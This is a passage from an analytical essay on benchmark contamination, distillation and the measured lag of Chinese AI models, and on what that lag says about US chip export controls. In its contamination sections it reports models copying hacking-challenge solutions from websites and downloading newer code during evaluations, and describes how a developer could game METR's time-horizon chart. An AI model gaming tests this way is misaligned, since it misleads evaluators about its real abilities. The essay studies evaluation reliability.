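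Paraphrasing hardly changed the ranking of the 47 public models. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that the model had gained more from contamination than its peers. All three involved Chinese models: Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on school maths, and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B on general knowledge. This is weak evidence of a national difference, because there are only three cases and the method flagged none of the InternLM models, which are also Chinese.

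The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Xiao and Cheng warn that the training behind newer reasoning models can hide memorisation from this kind of check. The method also can't reliably detect an advantage smaller than three to five points on a single benchmark. American models gained about 2.5 points a month on CAISI's average, so an undetected advantage of three to five points on every test could shorten China's measured lag by up to two months.

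### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The clearest evidence of contamination in recent models is from American models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to popular open-source Python projects, and the problems and original fixes are online. OpenAI created it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

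Many of the automatic checks are faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 couldn't solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the check looks for a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail.

The other reason is contamination, which means that a model has seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them could only be passed by using a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled that parameter from a later version of the software.

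OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems. Claude quoted a comment from the original code verbatim, and Gemini recited parts of the fix when given only a problem's identification number.

OpenAI's study didn't include any Chinese models, so it can't show which country's models gained more from memorization. But the 31 problems make up 6% of the test. If GPT-5.2 solved them all from memory, that added six points to its score, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's seven-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's run of the same test.

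OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's second audit, which found that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Models can also find answers during a test that they never saw in training. In 2025, CAISI searched its logs and found that GPT-5 and o3 had copied solutions to hacking challenges from websites, and that o3 had downloaded newer versions of code it was supposed to repair. CAISI found no successful case of either among the Chinese models it checked. The effect was small, since GPT-5 copied solutions three times on a test of 40 challenges, which could have added at most 7.5 points to its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*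 page, which now labels the test "Flawed", explains that Epoch prevents such copying by blocking internet access and deleting the code's later history.

### What DeepSeek V4's scores show

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months instead of the eight that CAISI found. Training aimed at public tests could explain the difference. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public SWE-bench Verified but by 34 on the private PortBench.

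Results for other models make this explanation less convincing.

| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | United States | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | United States | 73% | 41% |

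In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test and trailed it by 17 on the private one, a swing of 23 points between two American models. V4 Pro's swing against GPT-5.5 was only slightly larger, at 27 points. The gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.8 barely changed, with V4 Pro about 14 points behind on the public test and 17 behind on the private one.

GPT-5.4 mini is the best comparison for V4 Pro because their overall ability scores are close. If V4 Pro had gained more from preparing for SWE-bench Verified than the American model did, it should do better than GPT-5.4 mini on that test and worse on PortBench. It was slightly ahead on both. Both models may have gained from exposure to the public test, but there is no sign that the Chinese model gained more.

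The two tests also require different skills. A typical SWE-bench repair is a small change to an established Python library, whereas a PortBench task involves writing a whole command-line tool in another programming language. GPT-5.5 may simply be unusually good at the second kind of work.

Faulty checks could also make the gap on SWE-bench Verified look too small. The faults OpenAI found affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model with no inside knowledge might score at most 84%. If we count only the other problems, V4 Pro solved 88% and GPT-5.5 solved 96%, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of success 3.7 times V4 Pro's. That is close to the ratio of 4.5 on PortBench, whereas the raw scores give only 1.5. But 84% can't be a strict limit, because two Claude models scored higher, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the faulty checks required. With a limit of 90%, the ratio would be 1.9. The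 limit therefore explains some, and possibly most, of the difference between the tests.

V4 Pro's largest shortfall against GPT-5.5 was 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek's report didn't include that test. This suggests a simpler reason for the two-month figure: DeepSeek published results on tests where its model did well, which a developer can do without training on any of them.

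Moonshot's launch results for Kimi K3 were similarly selective. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored 18 points below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Comparisons across many tests

One pair of tests can't settle whether Chinese models do better on public tests in general. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on eight private tests and nine public ones, and found that open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on the private tests and four to six months on the public ones. For each test, the study recorded when a closed model and an open-weight model first passed a given score. DeepSeek-R1, for example, passed several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. For the period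 since mid-2024, the results are almost the same when only Chinese open-weight models are counted.

The extra four months on private tests are probably the best available estimate of how much public scores overstate Chinese models' abilities, but the estimate may be too high. All three reasoning tests in the study are private, so Chinese models may do worse on private tests partly because of what those tests cover. Running open-weight models on outside hosts may also have lowered their scores on some private tests. American companies have also had some access to "private" tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and evaluators send ARC-AGI puzzles to the companies' own servers when they test closed models.

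Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Cloutier and colleagues chose newer benchmarks to limit memorisation and ran most of the tests themselves. They found that open-weight models were catching up faster than before. Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months, which agrees with CAISI's result. But new tests don't prevent developers from training on similar tasks. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the combined benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable for their daily work.

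An early check on one Chinese model found no contamination. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR reworded the science questions in GPQA Diamond and obtained 18 more that the test's creators had never published. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, and about 10% better on the unpublished ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern. However, with only 18 unpublished questions, each one changes the score by more than five percentage points.

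Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to appear close behind. But Lambert thinks it would be naive to attribute their standing to this focus alone, since the models are strong. The evidence fits that view better than the claim that Chinese scores are mostly memorised.

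### How exposed METR's tasks are

METR's time horizons should be less affected by contamination than most public scores. METR reports that both the problem and the solution are public for 34 (15%) of the 228 tasks in version 1.1. These include one of the 66 one-step tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes another category of tasks, whose problems are online but whose solutions are not.

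METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, and most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its runs and Opus 4.5 in at most half.

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that involve making a program faster or better. Even so, leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, this shortens its lead by about three months over any model whose horizon stays the same without those tasks. METR can't repeat the check for Chinese models until it tests some on the new suite.

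Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* argued that the year's progress at the frontier had been between horizons of one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. METR had published a description of each HCAST task, and most tasks of about that length were hacking contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could hire contractors to write similar problems and train a model on them. If the model then solved one or two more of METR's tasks, its horizon could lengthen noticeably.

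shash42, who wrote the post, doesn't accuse any company of doing this on purpose. Companies have other reasons to improve at programming and machine learning, and METR tests the same skills. But the post points out that the makers of Kimi and DeepSeek could use this route to move up the chart.

The 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range span two doublings, or about seven tasks per doubling. If each extra success moves a model one task further along the list, it adds roughly a seventh of a doubling, or about 19 days of progress. Two extra successes would cut a country's lag by more than five weeks.

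A METR employee replied in the comments that many different curves produce the same exponential trend. Another reader added that the trend covers six years and appears in other data. These are good answers to doubts about whether AI is improving exponentially, but they don't help compare two models, because a few tasks can greatly affect the result.

There is no sign that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking towards METR's tasks. Such training should have shortened the model's lag by time horizon, but that lag was longer than its lag on Epoch's index.

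### Whether outsiders can trust a private test

Private tests have a serious drawback, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Anyone can read the problems in SWE-bench Verified and check OpenAI's complaints, but nobody outside CAISI can do the same for PortBench. In May, CAISI still hadn't published the detailed description it promised. Its readers couldn't tell if a third of PortBench's tasks were faulty, or if the tasks happened to suit American models.

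The usual argument for keeping a test private is that developers can train on a published one, which soon makes its scores less meaningful. Evaluators can reduce the need for others to trust them by letting an independent body inspect the tasks, or by publishing old tasks once they have replaced them. CAISI already works with UK AISI and could ask it to review PortBench. For public tests, Xiao and Cheng recommend publishing a second ranking based on paraphrased questions.

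The eight private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* come from several organizations, including METR, Epoch and the ARC Prize Foundation, so readers also don't have to rely on one benchmark owner. Most of these organizations have no role in government. The benchmarks' combined results are good evidence that China's lag is longer than public tests suggest, but they can't confirm the 34-point gap on PortBench, for which CAISI is still the only source.

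### Distillation and uneven ability

Distillation is harder to detect than contamination because the model may never have seen a test question. One possible sign is weakness in subjects that the stronger model refuses to discuss. In July 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests and so badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so outputs collected from its models would contain little about the subject. UK AISI and CAISI turned off such filters when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

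Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* fits this explanation. It puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with an average of four months overall since January.

CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which lagged less in hacking than overall. How weak Kimi K3 looks also depends on which American model we compare it with. It scored 32% on ExploitBench when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, far below the leading models' average, but Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks before it, had scored only 38% in CAISI's earlier test with its filters off. Moonshot may also have chosen not to work on hacking. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than its predecessor on another hacking test, even though Moonshot had left material about cyberattacks out of its training. If Claude's filters had caused the earlier weakness, Moonshot overcame it quickly.

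scaling01 noticed that since autumn 2025 the leading Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, and offers distillation as one possible reason. The others include training aimed at visible tests, the fact that catching up is easier than leading, and luck. All of these would produce the same rise in scores, so the rise alone can't show how much distillation contributed.

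If Moonshot did copy from Claude, the effect on its model's time horizon would depend on the mix of tasks in the test. Claude answers ordinary programming questions freely, and much of METR's suite is software work. A model trained on Claude's answers could therefore have nearly as long a time horizon as Claude and still be much worse at the hacking that Claude's filters block.

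## What a gap in scores says about export controls

Distillation also makes it harder to judge American export controls on AI chips. A Chinese company that trains its model on Claude's answers needs less computing power of its own, so its scores can stay close to American ones even when it is short of chips. People still cite the gap in scores as evidence that the controls work or have failed.

### Four years of controls

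The United States first targeted the machines that make chips. In 2018 it began urging the Netherlands to block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and cost over $100 million each. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would otherwise have received its first one in 2019.

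Controls directed at AI itself followed in October 2022.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports to China of the best AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking tools too. In October the US adds the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools |
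| April to August 2025 | The US stops sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allows them again |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centers |

In 2022 the Commerce Department said it wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such chips. According to AI Frontiers, officials had also been following the evidence that larger training runs produce better models, which made chips an obvious target for controls.

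Until November 2026, American law covered selling chips but not renting them. A Chinese company could legally train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips it could not have bought. The authorities suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of selling Chinese firms this kind of access, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). The Commerce Department now wants to stop companies from avoiding the controls by using data centers in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centers need a license to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need one to send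 advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American.

These official aims concern chips, tools and military uses, and none sets a gap in months between Chinese and American models. The target of a 12-to-24-month lead comes from Anthropic.

### One gap, two conclusions

Anthropic treats the gap as a sign that export controls have succeeded. In a May 2026 paper, it calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. It writes that without limits on chips, China would have had everything it needed to match or beat American AI.

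A July 2025 article in AI Frontiers came to the opposite conclusion about models. Chinese and American models seemed fairly evenly matched on benchmarks, so the article concluded that chip controls had "not seriously slowed" the improvement of Chinese ones. According to the same article, the controls did badly damage China's chip industry.

The argument resumed when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the American lead "gone" because Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. Axios also noted that Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips despite Washington's efforts. Many readers would have concluded that the controls had failed, though Axios did not say so.

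Two weeks later, Chris McGuire told CFR that China was six to eight months behind and "not falling further behind", and that it was becoming more reliant on American technology to stay there. The White House had similarly attributed Kimi K3's strength to banned chips and distillation, which it accused Moonshot of using. Officials have also used test results simply to claim that America is ahead. After CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", a claim that included no evidence about the cause.

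In November 2026 a new figure of nine months began to circulate, from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. According to the summary in Parekh's (2026) *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in internal discussions in October that the gap could widen to nine months, from about three to six, if American companies completely shut off distillation. This was a conditional estimate, not a measured lag. The researchers made it before the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips, and it depended on stopping distillation, which American companies themselves police. Yet the headline of Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* presents the nine months alongside both export controls and the distillation crackdown.

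| Who and when | Claimed gap | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers, July 2025 | No significant gap | General benchmarks |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | At least several months | Estimates it doesn't name |
| Axios, July 2026 | Lead "gone" | Arena's rankings |
| McGuire, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months | The only test cited is the UK and US governments' hacking assessment |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | 3 to 6 months, perhaps widening to 9 | Their own estimate |

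None of these claims is based on a time horizon. If METR's scores have influenced the debate on export controls, they have done so indirectly, by leading people to believe that a few months matter.

McGuire and Anthropic both recommend tighter controls, and it is hard to think of a gap in scores that would have changed their minds. On their reasoning, a large gap shows that controls work and should be strengthened, while a small one shows that Chinese companies are evading them. These claims could both be true, but if every possible gap supports the same policy, the size of the gap is not evidence for that policy.

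### What the gap would have been otherwise

The effect of the controls on the lag is

effect = lag with controls − lag without controls

Evaluators can measure only the lag with controls. Suppose it is seven months.

| Lag with controls | Lag without controls | Effect of controls | How this could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 month | Worked: added 6 months | With all the chips they could afford, Chinese companies would nearly have caught up |
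| 7 months | 7 months | Did nothing | Chinese companies got enough chips anyway, and lack of money or experience held them back |
| 7 months | 10 months | Backfired: removed 3 months | Scarcity forced them to find more efficient methods, which they wouldn't otherwise have looked for |

A test of models would give the same result in all three cases. A more accurate test wouldn't help, because the missing number is the result we would see if the United States had never imposed the controls.

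The usual substitute is a measurement from before the policy, but no good one exists. Epoch's average lag of seven months covers the period since 2023, after the first chip controls. The earliest Chinese model in METR's June 2025 comparison came out in June 2024. In that comparison, the Chinese lag fell from at least 18 months to about five in late 2024, while the controls were getting tighter. If the change in the lag were the effect of the policy, it would mean that export controls helped China.

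A company can also be months behind without export controls limiting its access to chips. The American model Amazon Ergo was nearly six months behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison, although Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford. Amazon may have put less effort into that model.

Anthropic's claim about what would have happened without controls depends on chips being the only thing China lacked. But Anthropic also says in its paper that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough computing power. If so, without the controls they would have bought more chips, but still far fewer than American companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. DeepSeek had the backing of a wealthy hedge fund, so this may be true of it but not of most of its competitors.

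### Why the effects arrive late

A company that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 26 months after the first export controls and 14 months after the United States banned the H800. The ban could not have had much effect on R1 by then, though some people judged the ban by R1 when it became famous in January 2025.

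Companies can also buy extra chips when they expect a rule to change. New chips take months to install, and a large model takes months to train on them. Controls on chipmaking tools take even longer to affect scores, because factories must first use the tools to make chips. A score from 2026 therefore reflects several years of rules.

The November 2026 rule will also take time to affect scores. Parekh reports that existing data centers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story citing people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

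Longer intervals between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a company is three months behind on the day of each release. With six months between releases, its lag grows to nine months before the next model resets it, and averages six; with a year between them, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. The lag measured on release days would be three months in both cases.

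### Ways round the controls, and other causes

Chinese developers have had at least three ways to benefit from American chips without buying them legally, and these have opened or closed at different times.

Smuggling has sometimes occurred on a very large scale. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until 2024. Anthropic says American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Parekh says that the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago and that renting chips abroad then became more popular.

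Renting mattered most to Moonshot. According to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information, the vast majority of the company's Nvidia computing power was outside China and was vital to training Kimi K3. The model's scores therefore don't show what a company can do without American chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance also trained their flagship models abroad, in Southeast Asia.

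Distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs to train a model, but doesn't give it any more. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relays a report that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek V4 both benefited from GPT-6 Astra's outputs. McGuire says Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, but thinks distillation can replace only part of the training process. Distillation also gets harder when American companies guard against it. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which one of The Business Times' sources attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation.

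tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data and those that come from the United States. Their American list includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American firms, espionage, and the use of American models as tools. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, but the division is just as useful here. Two Chinese models with identical scores could owe very different amounts to American technology, and the one that owed more would suffer more from a tighter rule.

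A small gap can mean that chips don't matter much, or that they matter a great deal and Chinese companies are getting them anyway. The second would be a failure of enforcement, which gives no reason to think that well-enforced controls would fail, although one can reasonably doubt that anyone could enforce them well enough.

### How a large shortage can produce a small lag

It seems odd that a country with about a ninth of its rival's computing power, on Parrack's estimate, could be only four to eight months behind. One explanation is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls very fast. If it falls by a factor of F each year, and the leader has R times as much to train with, then

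lag in months = 12 × log(R) / log(F)

The follower doesn't have enough compute to reach the leader's level today, so it waits until better methods sufficiently reduce the compute required. An earlier estimate, covering 2012 to 2023, put F at about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that F is between 16 and 60, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including the training that follows the initial stage.

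| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Lag if the leader has 3.5 times as much | Lag if the leader has 9 times as much | Extra lag from halving the follower's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 14 months | 24 months | 7.6 months |
| 16 times | 5.4 months | 9.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 60 times | 3.7 months | 6.4 months | 2.0 months |

The 3.5 is Parrack's ratio for a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. With MIRI's figures, a severe chip shortage produces a lag about as long as the one evaluators find, so the small gap is weak evidence that the controls failed to create a shortage. If the controls had halved China's computing power, they would have added only two or three months to the lag, which is less than the amount by which the tests disagree.

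This rough calculation assumes that each country trains on a fixed share of its chips and that new methods reach China immediately. Distillation probably accounts for some of the fast decline. If better safeguards slowed the yearly decline from 60-fold to 16-fold, a follower with a ninth of the leader's computing power would go from six months behind to more than nine, even if it lost no chips.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has published evidence that bears on both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress, or better training methods, has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

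A training run of 10²⁶ operations is large, but not impossible for a Chinese company. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 chips could finish the run in three months. China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024 alone, according to AI Frontiers. Export controls that leave a country with that many chips can't stop a determined company from doing a training run of this size.

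A model can also improve a great deal after the initial stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical at predicting text after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Anthropic had improved the later training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes.

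But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, relates it to progress through the formula

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

which is close to the square-root formula Cotra uses. Halving a company's research compute would cut its rate of progress to 73% of what it was, so after a year it would have made about three months less progress. Tadepalli applies the formula to METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers brings AI's share below half.

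Controls could therefore slow a country's own discoveries and still have little effect on its scores, as long as it can copy others' methods. The damage would show in China's scores if American companies kept their methods secret or if China had to take the lead. Anthropic's May paper attributed most past gains to computing power, which fits poorly with Kaplan's account, though the paper covered more than a decade and Kaplan only recent years.

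### Evidence closer to the chips

If the aim was to limit China's chips, it makes sense to look at chips before looking at models.

The best evidence on export controls concerns chip production. Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured by total processing power, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to AI Frontiers, without the controls SMIC would probably have bought many EUV tools and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC.

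Older, simpler chips provide a rough comparison. The United States hasn't restricted the tools for making them, and China's production has grown quickly, enough that Western firms invest less in that market. China's advanced chip industry, which couldn't buy the tools it needed, has stayed small. Advanced chips are also much harder to make, so access to tools can't explain the whole difference, but this is far better evidence that export controls have an effect than any gap between two models' scores.

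Installed computing power reflects the controls less directly than domestic chip production does, because companies can buy, smuggle or rent chips that their own country doesn't make. The United States has several times as much computing power as China by every estimate, but part of that gap would exist without the controls because American companies spend much more. An estimate of the controls' effect would have to exclude chips that Chinese companies couldn't have afforded anyway.

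We know little about the size of Chinese training runs, and outside estimates may be unreliable. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with roughly three trillion parameters, but one source told The Business Times that the November rule could push its launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which builds on a 750-billion-parameter model and, the company says, can match models three or four times that size. Z.ai seems to be working around a shortage with some success.

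Rationed access is a more visible sign of shortage. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its models after R1 became popular, presumably because it had too few chips to serve everyone. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames the chip controls. But AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, partly because state-owned firms run their data centers badly. A country can have too little good, well-run computing power and a surplus of poor or badly run computing power, but the idle chips suggest that management is also holding China back.

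Chinese developers mostly say that the controls hurt them. Liang said in July 2026 that China was six to 18 months behind, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". These people know their own constraints better than any outsider, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. A chip shortage is a respectable excuse for being behind, and complaints might persuade Washington to sell them more chips. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy. Anthropic also has an interest in the controls, since they hold back its competitors.

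The best case for the controls starts with their effect on chipmaking. They stopped SMIC from buying the tools it wanted, and China still makes few advanced chips. As a result, Chinese AI companies have had to smuggle chips, rent them, and economize on their use. When the United States and its companies closed several of these routes in late 2026, Chinese developers began warning of delays within weeks. Moonshot expected its release schedule to double in length, which it would have had no reason to expect if chips made no difference.

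The best argument against export controls is that after four years of them, Chinese companies still release models within months of the American frontier. Training one good model doesn't take a whole country's supply of chips, and Chinese companies have repeatedly found enough. The controls may also have encouraged Beijing to build up Huawei. Parekh, citing The New York Times, reports that Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. It could hardly do this if it expected always to depend on American supplies.

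I find nothing in the scores that decides between these cases.

The chip evidence supports the first view on production and probably on how widely China can deploy AI. The effect on the quality of China's best models may be a delay of only a few months, and nobody has measured it.

### How someone could measure the effect

A sudden change in the rules offers the best opportunity to measure the effect of export controls. The rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, 2026, so an analyst could compare Chinese lags before and after that date. But a simple comparison would mix the rule's effect with those of two earlier changes. American companies had tightened their defenses against distillation in September, and Parekh reports that Nvidia announced on November 17 that it was halting all sales to China.

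Comparing companies would help to separate them. Moonshot depended heavily on rented chips abroad, so the rule should hurt it more than a company that trains on chips inside China. If the distillation crackdown hurts both equally, it drops out of

effect of the rule = change in lag for exposed companies − change in lag for less exposed companies

Suppose the exposed companies' lag grows from six months to 11, and the other companies' lag from seven to nine. The rule would then have added 5 − 2 = 3 months to the exposed companies' lag. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the rule both groups' lags would have changed by the same amount. Analysts can partly check this by seeing whether the lags moved together before the rule.

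Finding a less exposed group won't be easy, because Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained abroad too and Z.ai expects delays. The rule could also hurt companies that never rented abroad if Moonshot and others start competing with them for chips in China. The comparison would then understate the rule's total effect.

There are also very few companies. Suppose each group had four, with lags that varied randomly by about three months from one release to the next. With one release per company before the rule and one after, the estimate would have a standard error of three months, so an effect smaller than about six months would be hard to distinguish from chance. Three releases per company on each side would lower that threshold to about three and a half months, but at two major releases a year, the three after the rule would take 18 months to arrive.

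Analysts could detect the effects of export controls earlier by tracking outcomes that depend more directly on chips, such as what Chinese companies pay to rent computing power, how often they limit customers' use, how large their training runs are and how long they go between releases. The Business Times has reported that data centers in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% from its level at the end of October. We would expect prices to fall if the rule were driving Chinese customers away, but weaker demand for AI generally would also lower them.

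For the models themselves, an evaluator would need to choose the tests and companies before seeing results, run the same private tasks on every major Chinese release, and record where each company trained its model. METR could do this with time horizons, but it would have to start with the Chinese models released before the rule, most of which it has never tested.
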